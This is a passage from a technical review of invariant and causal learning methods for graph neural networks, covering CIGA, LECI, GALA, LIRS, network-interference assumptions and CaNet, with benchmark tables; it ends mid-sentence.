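$$I(Y; S) = \text{Uni}(Y : S \mid C) + \text{Red}(Y : C, S)$$

Under FIIF, the spurious part has no unique information about the label, so if the subgraph left over after extracting the estimated causal part does have some, it must contain some of the true causal part. CIGAv2 rewards both unique and redundant information in the leftover subgraph, while RIG rewards only the redundant information, which the estimated causal part also carries.

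The 2022 paper compares CIGA with other methods on a version of Spurious-Motif that also changes the size of the graphs. The bias is the share of training graphs in which the base corresponds to the motif; the two are unrelated in the test graphs. The oracle trains on randomly shuffled data, so it faces no shift. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Bias 0.33 | Bias 0.60 | Bias 0.90 |
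|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.5 | 55.5 | 49.6 |
| DIR | 58.7 | 48.7 | 41.9 |
| CIGAv1 | 71.1 | 63.2 | 51.8 |
| CIGAv2 | 77.3 | 69.3 | 63.4 |
| Oracle | 88.7 | 88.7 | 88.7 |

CIGAv2 did best at every bias, though its scores varied by 3 to 9 points between runs. DIR did worse than ordinary training, and its scores varied even more.

The first column is also evidence about Premise 1. With three bases, a bias of 0.33 means that the base is unrelated to the label in the training data too. Ordinary training still scored 29 points below the oracle, and raising the bias to 0.90 lowered its score by another 10 points. Most of the failure in this benchmark therefore comes from something other than a spurious link between base and label, probably the change in graph size. CIGAv2's gain of 18 points at a bias of 0.33 can't come from removing such a link.

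### Using known environments

Some datasets record environments or let researchers derive them. For example, chemists can group molecules by scaffold with a simple algorithm. *Joint Learning of Label and Environment Causal Independence for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Gui, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses environment labels in a method called LECI, which trains two additional networks alongside the predictor. One predicts the environment from the selected subgraph, and the other predicts the label from the rest of the graph. LECI trains the module that selects edges to make both predictions inaccurate.

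One network keeps spurious pieces out of the selected subgraph, where they would help predict the environment. The other keeps causal pieces out of the leftover, where they would help predict the label. Both checks are needed because an empty subgraph provides no information about the environment, and an empty leftover provides none about the label.

Under FIIF and PIIF, even a correct leftover is informative about the label. LECI's guarantee for these cases is therefore based on considering only subgraphs that reveal nothing about the environment, then choosing the one whose leftover is least informative about the label. In experiments with three runs each, LECI reached 84.6% accuracy on GOOD-Motif, a synthetic dataset like Spurious-Motif, when the test graphs had new kinds of base, compared with 60.9% for ordinary training. The edge-selecting design scored 58.4% with neither additional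 network, 64.0% with only the environment network, and 62.1% with only the label network.

On a related dataset, LECI raised accuracy from 37.2% to 77.7% under FIIF, but only from 62.5% to 69.4% under PIIF. Gui and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the spurious part's stronger correlation with the label under PIIF.

LECI's guarantee requires that the environment doesn't affect the causal part and that every spurious piece is associated with the environment. The first condition fails if one laboratory tests more acids than another. The second fails for the two-piece graphs in environments (0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3), because half of the bases are trees in both, so the base alone doesn't help predict the environment. The motif and the base both pass the environment check. They also score equally on the label check, because each matches the label in 80% of the pooled graphs. VREx could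 separate them using the same environment labels, because a rule based on the base has error rates of 10% and 30% in the two environments, while a rule based on the motif has an error rate of 20% in both.

### When no algorithm can tell the parts apart

Without environment labels, the graphs in this example form a single pool, and equal numbers from (0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3) give (0.2, 0.2). The motif and the base both match the label in 64% of the pooled graphs. Only the motif matches in 16%, only the base in another 16%, and neither in 4%.

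In a second world, the roles are reversed. The base is the invariant part and matches the label 80% of the time in every environment, while the motif matches it 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. Pooling these environments gives the same four percentages. An algorithm that receives only the pooled data has to give the same answer in both worlds, so it must be wrong in one of them. More data would make the four percentages more precise but would not show which world they came from.

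This is the impossibility result of Chen and colleagues' 2023 paper. It applies to any algorithm, including those that first try to infer the environments from the pooled graphs. It also applies to RIG, because the redundant information RIG uses is the same whichever part we call causal. If an algorithm mistakenly chooses the motif in the second world, and the motif matches the label only 10% of the time in a new environment, 90% of its predictions there will be wrong.

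The paper then proposes two assumptions that it calls minimal for learning the invariant part:

- *Variation sufficiency:* for every spurious subgraph, at least two training environments differ in how it relates to the label, while the invariant subgraph's relation stays the same.
- *Variation consistency:* in every training environment, $H(C \mid Y) \neq H(S \mid Y)$. The paper explains this as a consistent ranking, so that the same part is the stronger clue in all of them.

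Variation sufficiency is necessary even with environment labels, because a spurious part that never varies looks the same as an invariant one. Variation consistency rules out the example above, where the base is a stronger clue than the motif in one environment and a weaker one in the other.

The two assumptions still don't determine the answer. Both worlds in the next table satisfy them, and both produce the pooled data (0.2, 0.1).

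| | Noise in the motif, by environment | Noise in the base, by environment | Invariant part |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.05 and 0.15 | Motif |
| World 2 | 0.15 and 0.25 | 0.10 and 0.10 | Base |

The base is the stronger clue in all four environments, so the ranking is consistent in both worlds. The impossibility proof also covers this case, since it doesn't require the two pooled noise levels to be equal. To choose between the worlds, a researcher has to know whether the stronger clue is the invariant one. CIGA assumes it is, while another method, DisC, assumes the opposite and removes whatever the network learns first.

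Researchers also can't check the assumptions on pooled data. The pooled noise of 0.1 in the base could come from two environments with noise of 0.05 and 0.15, which would satisfy variation sufficiency if the motif is invariant, or from two with 0.1 each, which would not. Variation consistency can't be checked either, because it concerns the separate environments and pooling leaves only the averages. With environment labels, researchers can see whether a candidate's relation to the label varies in the training data, but if it doesn't, they still can't tell whether it would vary elsewhere.

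Background knowledge may settle the question in some cases. Chen and colleagues suggest that the way chemists collect data is very unlikely to change whether a functional group or a scaffold correlates more strongly with the property being predicted. This may be plausible for a well-understood property, but in that case a chemist could often name the functional group without an algorithm. For Premise 2, the result means that identifying the invariant part from pooled data requires outside information about which correlations are likely to change.

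### A deliberately biased assistant

The 2023 paper's own method, GALA, uses a second model, called the assistant, that is meant to misclassify some graphs. The assistant is trained in the ordinary way, so it tends to rely on the strongest correlation. GALA divides the training graphs into those the assistant classifies correctly and those it gets wrong. It then applies CIGA's contrastive loss to pairs of graphs that have the same label but come from different groups.

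Suppose the pooled data are (0.3, 0.1) and the assistant model relies entirely on the base. Among graphs labelled +1, it classifies those with trees correctly and those with wheels incorrectly. Two graphs drawn from different groups therefore always have different bases. The motif is a house in 70% of each group, so it is the only part such pairs tend to share, and GALA selects it.

Chen and colleagues tested this on graphs with three classes. The table lists the strength of the invariant correlation first, then the strength of the spurious one. A strength of 0.7 means that the corresponding part of the graph copies the label with probability 0.7 and is otherwise random, so it matches the label 80% of the time. In the test graphs, the base is unrelated to the label. Scores are percentage accuracies averaged over five runs.

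| Method | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.7 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.3 | 75.7 | 51.4 | 42.7 |
| Ordinary training with edge selection | 83.8 | 83.1 | 53.4 | 38.3 |
| GREA, a refinement of DIR | 82.9 | 82.7 | 50.3 | 39.0 |
| GIL, which infers environments | 83.5 | 82.7 | 51.8 | 40.1 |
| CIGA | 84.0 | 83.2 | 57.9 | 43.6 |
| GALA | 84.3 | 83.7 | 76.4 | 72.5 |
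| Oracle | 84.7 | 85.4 | 84.3 | 78.4 |

When the spurious correlation is stronger than the invariant one, GALA does much better than CIGA and ordinary training. With an invariant strength of 0.7 and a spurious strength of 0.9, it scores 72.5%, compared with 43.6% for CIGA, 42.7% for ordinary training and 78.4% for the oracle. When the invariant correlation is stronger, the methods perform about the same as ordinary training with the same edge-selecting design. Most of CIGA's advantage over a plain network in the two left-hand columns therefore comes from that design rather than the causal objective.

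GALA's success in all four columns seems to contradict the impossibility result. When the motif is the stronger clue, as at strengths of 0.8 and 0.6, an assistant that relies on it should make the motif look unstable, and GALA should select the base. Chen and colleagues reply that the assistant learns both correlations in that case. Their theorem also adds the condition that the spurious parts in the two groups share no information once the label is known. They treat this as a consequence of variation sufficiency, but Worlds 1 and 2 show that sufficiency and consistency alone can't determine which part is spurious.

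The validation data, which researchers use to choose a method's settings and decide when to stop training, are another possible explanation. In this experiment, the spurious correlation was up to 0.2 weaker in the validation graphs than in the training graphs. A version of GALA that relied on the base would score worse on the validation graphs, so the choice of settings used outside information about which correlation was unstable. The comparison with the other methods is fair because they had the same validation graphs, but the experiment doesn't show that GALA can find the invariant part from pooled training data alone.

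### Learning the spurious part first, or doing without environments

Later methods replace the missing information in other ways. In *Learning Graph Invariance by Harnessing Spuriosity*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that methods such as IRMv1 and VREx may stop after finding a few invariant features if these are enough to predict the training labels. Their method, LIRS, learns the spurious features first and then removes them from the features that ordinary training finds. *Pruning Spurious Subgraphs for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) does something similar with edges, removing spurious ones instead of selecting causal ones.

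LIRS works in four steps:

1. An existing method, GSAT, estimates which nodes belong to the causal part.
2. An encoder learns, without labels, a representation of the whole graph that has a lot in common with the nodes outside this part and little with those inside it. This representation is supposed to contain only spurious features.
3. LIRS groups the graphs of each class into clusters by their spurious features.
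4. The final network learns to predict the labels under a penalty that uses the clusters to remove the spurious features. Graphs with an unusual spurious part for their class receive more weight.

To test whether LIRS finds more of the invariant features, Yao and colleagues trained networks on two datasets of graphs with three invariant subgraphs each. They then removed two of the three subgraphs from test graphs that the networks had classified correctly. A network that has learned all three should remain confident. On a scale where 0 means no change in confidence, the change in one dataset was 0.36 for IRMv1, 0.32 for VREx and 0.15 for LIRS, and results in the other were similar. On GOOD-Motif, LIRS scored 75.5% with new bases and 75.0% with new graph sizes, compared with 68.7% and 51.7% for ordinary training.

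Instead of using environment labels, LIRS assumes that GSAT's estimate is roughly right. Yao and colleagues show that the second step's training objective moves further from the intended one as the estimate gets worse. As a safeguard, LIRS uses the estimate for a graph only if removing the supposed causal part substantially changes the prediction. But if GSAT mistook the base for the causal part, and the base predicts the label well, the estimate would still pass this check. LIRS would then treat the motif as spurious and remove it, much as DIR removes the true signal after a wrong first guess.

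*A Unified Invariant Learning Framework for Graph Classification* (Sui, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses failures of variation sufficiency, where a non-causal feature is stable across all the training environments. Its method, UIL, also assumes that the causal parts of graphs in the same class have a similar structure, as when acidic molecules all contain the same group of atoms. UIL summarises the selected subgraphs of each class with a graphon, a function that gives the probability of an edge between different kinds of nodes, and penalises differences between the graphons from different environments. This helps if the stable non-causal features vary in structure, but not if nearly every graph labelled +1 has a tree as its base in every training environment, because the bases are then as similar to each other as the motifs.

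In *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization*, Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2025) do not divide the data into environments. They assume that the causal part's distribution changes less between environments than that of any other part, and they measure this change by the size (norm) of a network's representations. When they rewired a growing share of the edges in test graphs, both the norm and the accuracy fell. Their method, IDG, therefore selects subgraphs whose representations have a large norm.

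Qiu and colleagues prove that the causal part changes least, but their proof assumes that environments mainly affect the other parts. This assumption can fail if the distribution of the causal part changes, for example because a new collection of molecules contains many more acids. It can also fail if the other parts stay the same. In two-piece graphs, half the bases are trees and half are wheels in every environment, so choosing the part whose distribution changes least does not favor the motif.

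## What causal claims from network data assume

A causal claim goes further than a stable prediction because it concerns what would happen if somebody changed something. Suppose a university offers basketball lessons. Let $T_i$ be 1 if student $i$ takes them and 0 otherwise, and let $Y_i$ be whether the student plays basketball a year later. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (Bhadra and Schweinberger, 2025) writes $Y_i(\mathbf{t})$ for the outcome student $i$ would have if the treatments of all $n$ students were $\mathbf{t} = (t_1, \ldots, t_n)$. There are $2^n$ possible assignments, and the data contain outcomes under only one. Researchers need several assumptions to draw conclusions about the others.

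### A well-defined intervention

Consistency is the assumption that links the data to the hypothetical outcomes:

$$Y_i = Y_i(\mathbf{t}) \quad \text{whenever} \quad \mathbf{T} = \mathbf{t}$$

A causal claim about a treatment makes sense only if the treatment has a single meaning. Taking lessons probably does, but having ten friends doesn't. Suppose that going from five friends to ten raises a student's probability of playing from 30% to 50% if the new friends are classmates, and leaves it at 30% if they are online contacts. If three quarters of the students with ten friends met the extra ones in class and the rest met them online, 45% of students with ten friends play, which is not the figure that either way of adding friends would produce.

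Nodes that stand for many things cause the same trouble. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of a brain network with one node for the prefrontal cortex, which has dozens of subregions. An experiment on one subregion may not test a claim about the whole node. The intervention $do(G)$ in Wu and colleagues' 2024 paper is also hard to picture. In a friendship network, a student's features belong to the ego-graphs of all the student's friends, so nobody could set one ego-graph and leave the others unchanged.

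Researchers can't test consistency with data, because it depends on how the treatment is defined. They can only specify the intervention precisely, as Mesinovic and colleagues recommend by analogy with clinical trial protocols.

### Interference between nodes

The standard theory also assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome:

$$Y_i(\mathbf{t}) = Y_i(\mathbf{t}') \quad \text{whenever} \quad t_i = t'_i$$

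Interference occurs when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. Suppose student $i$ plays with probability $0.2 + 0.2\,t_i + 0.3\,z_i$, where $t_i$ is 1 if the student takes lessons and 0 otherwise, and $z_i$ is the share of the student's friends who take lessons. If a coin flip decides who takes lessons, students who take them are on average 20 percentage points more likely to play than students who don't. An analyst who ignored interference would conclude that giving everybody lessons, rather than nobody, adds 20 points, when it adds 50.

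Researchers can allow interference if they know its form. An exposure mapping $f_i$ summarises everything about the treatments that matters to node $i$, so that

$$f_i(\mathbf{t}) = f_i(\mathbf{t}') \quad \text{implies} \quad Y_i(\mathbf{t}) = Y_i(\mathbf{t}')$$

In the example, $f_i(\mathbf{t}) = (t_i, z_i)$. A mapping that covers only direct neighbours can fail if nodes' outcomes affect their neighbours' outcomes. Suppose each node's outcome is $\beta t_i$ plus half the average outcome of its neighbours. Treating every node then adds $\beta(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + \ldots) = 2\beta$ to each outcome, and a quarter of that increase comes through chains of two or more steps.

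Researchers can test for interference in a randomised experiment. Shalizi and Thomas showed that researchers can't separate contagion from homophily in observational data without strong assumptions. Bhadra and Schweinberger add that, with data from a single point in time, researchers can't even tell which of two neighbours' outcomes affected the other. Node-classification datasets often record each label only once, so researchers can't use them to tell whether labels spread.

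### Unmeasured confounding

Exchangeability, or ignorability, means that the treatments people received give no information about how they would have fared under other treatments, once the analysis accounts for the measured confounders $C$ and the network $\mathcal{G}$:

$$\mathbf{T} \perp \{\mathbf{Y}(\mathbf{t}) : \text{all } \mathbf{t}\} \mid C, \mathcal{G}$$

Unless treatment is randomised, researchers must measure every confounder, and on a network these include the neighbours' characteristics. Suppose a study estimates how a friend's lessons affect whether a student plays. If students from rich families take lessons more often and also lend their friends equipment, the friend's family income affects both the friend's lessons and whether the student plays, so controlling for the student's own income isn't enough. Bong, Fogarty and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects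 under Network Interference*, therefore condition on the measured characteristics of the node and all its neighbours.

Unmeasured confounding can make a useless treatment look effective. Mesinovic and colleagues describe how drugs that reduce stomach acid can seem to protect the heart because doctors prescribe them with aspirin. A drug-recommendation model that learned this association could recommend the wrong drug to a heart patient.

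As in the job-training example, no test on the same data can rule out a hidden confounder. But researchers can calculate how strong the confounder would have to be to overturn their result, as Clark did for the votes on the bank rescue.

### Positivity

In its strongest form, positivity requires every assignment of treatments across the network to have a positive probability. For the effect on one node, Bong and colleagues need this only for the node and its neighbours:

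$$P(T_{N_i} = t \mid X_{N_i}, \mathcal{G}) > 0 \quad \text{for every } t$$

Here $N_i$ contains node $i$ and its neighbours, and $X_{N_i}$ is their measured characteristics. If a student has ten friends, and each of the eleven either takes lessons or doesn't, there are $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ possible patterns. If coin flips decide who takes lessons, positivity holds, but a sample of 1,000 such students can't include every pattern.

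An exposure mapping greatly reduces the number of combinations to consider. If only the student's own lessons and the number of friends with lessons matter, there are 22. But about one in 1,000 of these students has no friends taking lessons, and we need those students to estimate what happens when nobody takes lessons.

If groups of friends always sign up together, positivity fails completely. No student takes lessons alone, so the data can't separate the effect of a student's own lessons from the effect of the friends' lessons. A neural network would still produce an estimate for a student who takes lessons alone, but the estimate would come from assumptions built into the model about combinations that never occur in the data.

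Researchers can partly check positivity by counting the nodes with each combination of treatments and characteristics. But a count of zero doesn't show whether the combination is impossible or just rare, and nobody can count combinations that involve hidden confounders.

### Replication within one network

Bhadra and Schweinberger warn that even if all these conditions hold, the conditions may not be enough to identify an effect under interference. The main obstacle is the lack of independent replication, because a single network may be only one draw from a joint process, as in Lee and Ogburn's coin-flip example.

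Bong and colleagues replace the missing replication with two further assumptions. One is locality: given the treatments, characteristics and edges in a node's neighbourhood, distant parts of the network have a negligible influence on the node. The other is homogeneity: nodes with similar neighbourhoods respond in similar ways. Together these let one function describe the expected outcome of every node:

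$$\mathbb{E}[Y_i \mid T_{N_i}, X_{N_i}, \mathcal{G}] = \mu(T_{N_i}, X_{N_i}, \mathcal{G}_{N_i})$$

where $\mathcal{G}_{N_i}$ is the part of the network within the neighbourhood. A graph neural network makes much the same assumption when it uses the same weights for every node. If lessons help on a campus with a good coach and do nothing on another, and the data don't record the coaching, a shared function may give an average effect that is wrong on both.

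Bong and colleagues' method, KECENI, first fits two models, one of how outcomes depend on the measured characteristics and one of how treatments do. It uses both models to adjust each node's outcome for confounding, and the adjusted outcome is correct on average if either model is correct. It then averages the adjusted outcomes over nodes whose neighbourhoods resemble the one of interest, giving closer matches more weight. The analyst has to choose what counts as similar, and Bong and colleagues note that no choice is always best.

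Researchers can partly test homogeneity by comparing regions of the network, but they can't tell from one network whether a peculiarity affects all of it.

### What causal representation learning proves

These conditions apply to treatments and outcomes that researchers have already defined and measured. Causal representation learning in the strict sense has to recover the variables first. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) shows that 30 earlier results about when this is possible are special cases of one theorem.

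The theorem assumes several sets of observations, or views, each of which comes from hidden variables through a smooth, invertible function. A block $z_A$ of the hidden variables is invariant if some known property of it is the same in at least two views. Depending on the data, this property might be:

- the exact values, as when two sensors record the same event
- the distribution, as when an intervention changes only other variables
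- the way the variables depend on their values at the previous time step

The learner must find a representation that has this property across the views and keeps all the information in the block. The theorem says that the result is

$$\hat{z}_A = h(z_A)$$

for some smooth, invertible function $h$. Suppose two universities differ in their students' ages but have the same joint distribution of free time and interest in sport. If the other conditions hold, the learner can recover free time and interest as a block, but the two coordinates might be their sum and their difference. That is enough to predict whether students play basketball, but neither coordinate shows what would happen if the university gave students more free time.

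Two views can be enough to recover a block, but the learner must know which views share it and, in general, how many variables it contains. The views must also differ enough that no function of the other hidden variables looks invariant. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' example, two unstable features had a stable sum in both training environments, which violates this last condition.

The learner generally can't recover hidden variables outside every invariant block. In the example, it couldn't recover age if age were correlated with free time. Yao and colleagues show an exception for variables that are independent of the invariant block, provided the representation keeps all the information in the observations.

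Separating the variables within a block requires more data. Under the theorem's conditions, one intervention on each hidden variable is enough. These interventions can be imperfect, which means they change how a variable depends on its causes without cutting it off from them. Recovering the causal arrows generally takes two perfect interventions per variable. With imperfect ones, researchers can usually learn only which variables cause which others, directly or indirectly. They can also replace interventions with assumptions about the form of the equations.

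Recovering variables doesn't show that they are causal. Yao and colleagues showed this with a chain of three variables, $z_1 \to z_2 \to z_3$. They gave $z_2$ a new distribution but let $z_3$ keep responding to the old value of $z_2$, which no real intervention could do. Existing methods still recovered $z_1$ and $z_3$ about as well as the theorem predicts, with $R^2$ scores of 0.86 and 0.87, compared with 0.07 for $z_2$. The methods needed two distributions to stay the same, whether or not the change had a causal meaning.

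A typical node-classification dataset provides almost none of what the theorem requires. Cora has one graph, one label per paper and no interventions. Its features are discrete, since they record which words a paper contains, and Yao and colleagues leave discrete variables out of their theory. Splitting the papers by year would give several environments, but researchers would still need to know which hidden variables kept the same distribution. They would also need to know this for the artificial graphs that EERM generates, since its edits may change causal relations too. For data like these, the strict theory doesn't support Premise 2.

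### Recovering hidden confounders from neighbours

Some researchers use the network as the missing source of variation. In *Causal Effect Estimation under Networked Interference without Networked Unconfoundedness Assumption*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025) give the example of flu vaccination. Income may affect both who gets vaccinated and who falls ill, but privacy rules may keep it out of the data. They divide the hidden confounders $U$ into those that affect only the person, those that affect only the person's neighbours, and those that affect both. The data contain noisy traces of these confounders, $X = f(U) + \varepsilon$, such as a person's spending.

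Their method, CaLaNet, uses the neighbours' observed features $X_N$ in place of an environment label. It assumes that the distribution of $U$ given $X_N$ belongs to an exponential family, a broad class that includes the normal distribution, with parameters $\lambda(X_N)$. If $k$ is the number of these parameters, the data must include $k+1$ neighbourhoods for which the matrix

$$L = \big(\lambda(x_{N_1}) - \lambda(x_{N_0}), \ldots, \lambda(x_{N_k}) - \lambda(x_{N_0})\big)$$

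is invertible. Each hidden variable has at least two parameters, so five hidden variables require at least 11 different neighbourhoods. The theorem then recovers each hidden variable up to its order in the list and an invertible change of scale. A second theorem sorts the variables into the three groups by whose outcomes they help predict. Given all this, adjusting for the recovered variables identifies the effects of a person's own vaccination and of the neighbours'.

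The condition on $L$ requires a person's hidden confounders to be related to the neighbours' observed features, as they would be if people with similar incomes live near each other. Chen and colleagues say that interference provides the extra information, but if the confounders and these features were unrelated, $\lambda$ would be constant, $L$ would contain only zeros, and the recovery would fail however strongly vaccinations protected the neighbours. The effect estimates also require positivity and assume that interference comes only from direct neighbours, through a known summary.

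On two social networks with simulated treatments and outcomes, CaLaNet had smaller errors than eight other methods. But the simulation doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. In it, a person receives treatment exactly when a score based on their own and their neighbours' confounders is above average. The probability of treatment given those confounders is therefore 0 or 1, which violates positivity. The accurate estimates probably depend on the simple form of the simulated outcomes, which lets a model extrapolate to combinations of confounders and treatment that never occur.

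### When an effect in fair node classification is identified

A bank might want to know whether its loan model would treat applicants differently if they and everyone around them had a different ethnicity. *Causally Fair Node Classification on Non-IID Graph Data* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies this question when a sensitive attribute $S$ affects a feature $X$, such as income, both directly and through neighbours. Different equations then describe people with different neighbourhoods, so ordinary backdoor adjustment doesn't apply directly.

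The Weisfeiler–Lehman algorithm can make nodes comparable by giving each one a colour. All nodes start with the same colour. In each round, two nodes of the same colour continue to share a colour only if their neighbours had the same mix of colours. After one round, the colour shows how many neighbours a node has, and later rounds add detail about the surrounding edges.

Dai and colleagues then need two conditions. Decomposability means that each node's value arises in two steps that work the same way everywhere,

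$$a = g(\mathbf{s}, c), \qquad x = f(a, u)$$

where $\mathbf{s}$ holds the attributes of the node and its neighbours, $c$ is the colour, $a$ summarises the neighbourhood and $u$ is noise. Graph Independence means that $u$ is independent of $c$. Under both conditions, adjusting for colour identifies the effect of giving everybody the attribute $s$:

$$P(x \mid do(\mathbf{s} = s)) = \sum_c P(x \mid \mathbf{s} = s, c)\, P(c)$$

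Positivity is needed here too, so for every colour, the data must allow neighbourhoods in which everyone has the same attribute. If half the population has the attribute, independently of the edges, only about one in 2,000 people with ten neighbours shares it with all ten. Dai and colleagues' method, MPVA, learns the summary $a$ with a graph neural network instead of estimating each colour separately, so it relies on that network to extrapolate.

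If Graph Independence fails, the effect is not identifiable in general. Suppose a person's place of origin affects both ethnicity and the number of contacts, while sociability affects both the number of contacts and income. Without adjustment for colour, this path stays open:

$$\text{ethnicity} \leftarrow \text{origin} \to \text{colour} \to \text{income}$$

Adjusting for colour closes it but opens another, because colour is a collider:

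$$\text{ethnicity} \leftarrow \text{origin} \to \text{colour} \leftarrow \text{sociability} \to \text{income}$$

If nobody has recorded origin or sociability, more data won't help.

The proof also assumes that the attribute doesn't affect the edges. If discrimination leaves one group with fewer contacts, colour is partly an effect of ethnicity, and adjusting for colour removes part of the harm the bank wants to measure.

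Dai and colleagues tested MPVA on credit data with simulated networks, where they knew the true effect. In one dataset, changing everybody's attribute changed the share of favourable predictions from an ordinary GCN by 69 points. MPVA's estimate was 67, while a causal measure that ignored neighbours gave 5. Training a GCN to be fair by the measure that ignored neighbours left the true effect at 70 points. Using MPVA's estimate as the training penalty reduced the effect to less than 1 point, with accuracy of 94.9%, compared with 97.2% for the ordinary GCN. This is good evidence that ignoring interference can hide a large effect. However, the simulated data follow the network model that MPVA assumes. The true effect is unknown on real data, so Dai and colleagues measured fairness there with MPVA itself.

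### Identification beyond independent data

In *Symmetries and Causality*, Rabel and Runge (2026) give a general account of where replication comes from. Their theory allows at most one observation of each variable, so repetition comes from symmetries, which are changes to the data's arrangement that leave a causal mechanism the same. For independent samples, the symmetry is that their order doesn't matter. For a time series, it might be that the mechanism is the same every day, or every third day. A mechanism learned from one part of the data then applies wherever the symmetry holds, including in a hypothetical situation the researcher asks about.

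In one example, a factory wants to replace one step of a three-step production process. It has a record of the existing process and separate test results for the new step. Neither dataset shows the new process running, but the theory gives conditions under which researchers can combine the mechanisms from both to predict the new process's output.

For a graph, the natural symmetry is that nodes with the same kind of neighbourhood follow the same mechanism, much as Bong and colleagues assume. Rabel and Runge define each mechanism as having a fixed number of causes, so nodes with two neighbours and nodes with 16 would need separate mechanisms unless a known rule first reduced each neighbourhood to a summary of fixed size.

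The theory also excludes causal loops. Rabel and Runge suggest merging the variables in a loop into one, but if all friends influence each other's labels, this would merge a whole connected network into a single observation. Recording labels over time would avoid the problem, because a label can only affect later ones. The theory provides no method for discovering the symmetries, so researchers have to justify them from knowledge of the network.

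### Which assumptions the methods state

Mesinovic and colleagues sort the causal claims of graph methods into three tiers. Tier 1 methods use causal ideas in their design but make no causal claims. Tier 2 methods estimate causal structures or effects under stated assumptions, and their results agree with existing knowledge. Tier 3 methods claim new causal discoveries, which requires a plausible mechanism, replication in at least two independent groups, an experiment or prospective study, and an analysis of how sensitive the result is to hidden confounding. None of the five classes of method they review reaches Tier 3.

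They also warn of "causal-washing", which is describing a method in causal terms without the evidence to support them. Authors often omit assumptions such as positivity, the absence of hidden confounders, and faithfulness. Faithfulness means that variables are independent in the data only if the causal diagram implies it, not because effects happen to cancel out.

The first five rows of the table use their classes and tiers. Their list of assumptions for these classes doesn't mention positivity, interference or replication. The third column lists further requirements for a causal claim that are often left out.

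| Family of methods | Assumptions stated | Often left unstated | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating causal from spurious parts, or learning invariant features (such as DIR and DisC) | The graph divides into causal and non-causal parts, and the causal part stays predictive under shift | What an intervention on a part would be; how to know which correlations will change | 1–2 |
| Predicting the results of interventions | The causal diagram is known, at least approximately; some methods model confounders | Positivity; interventions that match what the nodes represent | 1–2 |
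| Generating counterfactual graphs | The data at least partly identify the hidden causal structure, and a model can learn its equations | Positivity, since altered graphs may be unlike any in the training data | 1–2 |
| Causal discovery | Faithfulness; some methods also rule out hidden confounders | Enough independent observations | 1–2 |
| Causal fairness constraints | The causal diagram is correct and the data include the relevant confounders | No interference between people, or interference of a known form | 2 |
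| Estimating effects under interference (KECENI, CaLaNet, MPVA) | Positivity, a known form of interference, and confounders that researchers can measure, recover or adjust for | How much independent information a single network contains, though KECENI does state locality and homogeneity | Not graded |
| Causal representation learning in the strict sense | Known groups of views, smooth invertible functions and enough variation between views | How much data is enough; what real intervention would change a recovered variable | Not graded |

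## Adjusting for a hidden environment

Backdoor adjustment requires data on the confounder, but graph datasets rarely record the environment. CaNet, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, infers an environment from the graph and adjusts for that instead.

### How CaNet works

In CaNet's causal diagram, the environment $E$ affects both the ego-graph $G$ and the label $Y$. The weights of a trained network depend on which environments were in the training data, so its prediction $\hat{Y}$ depends on $E$ too. To remove this influence, CaNet aims for

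$$p(\hat{Y} \mid do(G)) = \sum_e p(\hat{Y} \mid G, E = e)\, p_0(e)$$

where $p_0(e)$ is the probability of each environment, regardless of the ego-graph.

The formula works well if the data record the environment. Suppose a social network covers two equally large communities. In the first, 80% of users have young friends and 60% like basketball. In the second, both figures are 20%. Within each community, having young friends is unrelated to liking basketball. In the pooled data, 52% of users with young friends like basketball, compared with 28% of the others. Adjusting for community gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 40% for both groups, which removes the spurious correlation.

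Without a record of the environment, CaNet trains two models together. An estimator $q(E \mid G)$ gives each node a probability for each of $K$ pseudo-environments, and a predictor uses the ego-graph and the pseudo-environment to predict the label. Together they maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(E \mid G)}\big[\log p(\hat{Y} \mid G, E)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(E \mid G)\,\|\,p_0(E)\big)$$

The first term rewards correct predictions. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. CaNet sets $p_0$ to give every pseudo-environment the same probability, so this term penalises the estimator for favouring any of them. With three pseudo-environments, the penalty is 0 for equal probabilities, 0.46 for probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and 1.10 when one pseudo-environment has a probability of 1. The whole expression is a lower bound on $\log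 p(\hat{Y} \mid do(G))$, the target, so increasing the expression raises that bound. In practice, CaNet multiplies the penalty by an adjustable weight $\lambda$.

Each layer has its own pseudo-environments and works as follows:

1. The estimator calculates $K$ probabilities from the node's current representation.
2. CaNet adds random noise to turn these into weights $e_{i1}, \ldots, e_{iK}$ that sum to 1.
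3. Each of $K$ branches carries out message passing with its own learned weights.
4. The node's new representation is a mixture of the branches:

$$h_i^{\text{new}} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_{ik}\Big[W_{1,k}\, h_i + W_{2,k} \sum_{j \in N(i)} \frac{h_j}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\Big]\Big)$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$. This version builds on the GCN, and another builds on the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

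Wu and colleagues don't require the pseudo-environments to match real ones. They report that even when node features partly reveal the environment, as a paper's publication year does, labels based on those features may not be informative enough to guide training.

### What adjusting for an inferred environment achieves

The method's equations imply a problem with its causal interpretation. A confounder must be related to the input, but the KL term pushes the pseudo-environment to be independent of the ego-graph. If the two become fully independent, there is nothing to adjust for. If the estimator instead tracks the ego-graph closely, each kind of ego-graph occurs with only one pseudo-environment, so positivity fails.

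A compromise between the two doesn't help. The estimator uses only the ego-graph and random noise, so once the ego-graph is known, the pseudo-environment $\tilde{E}$ gives no further information about the label. Where positivity holds, this means that

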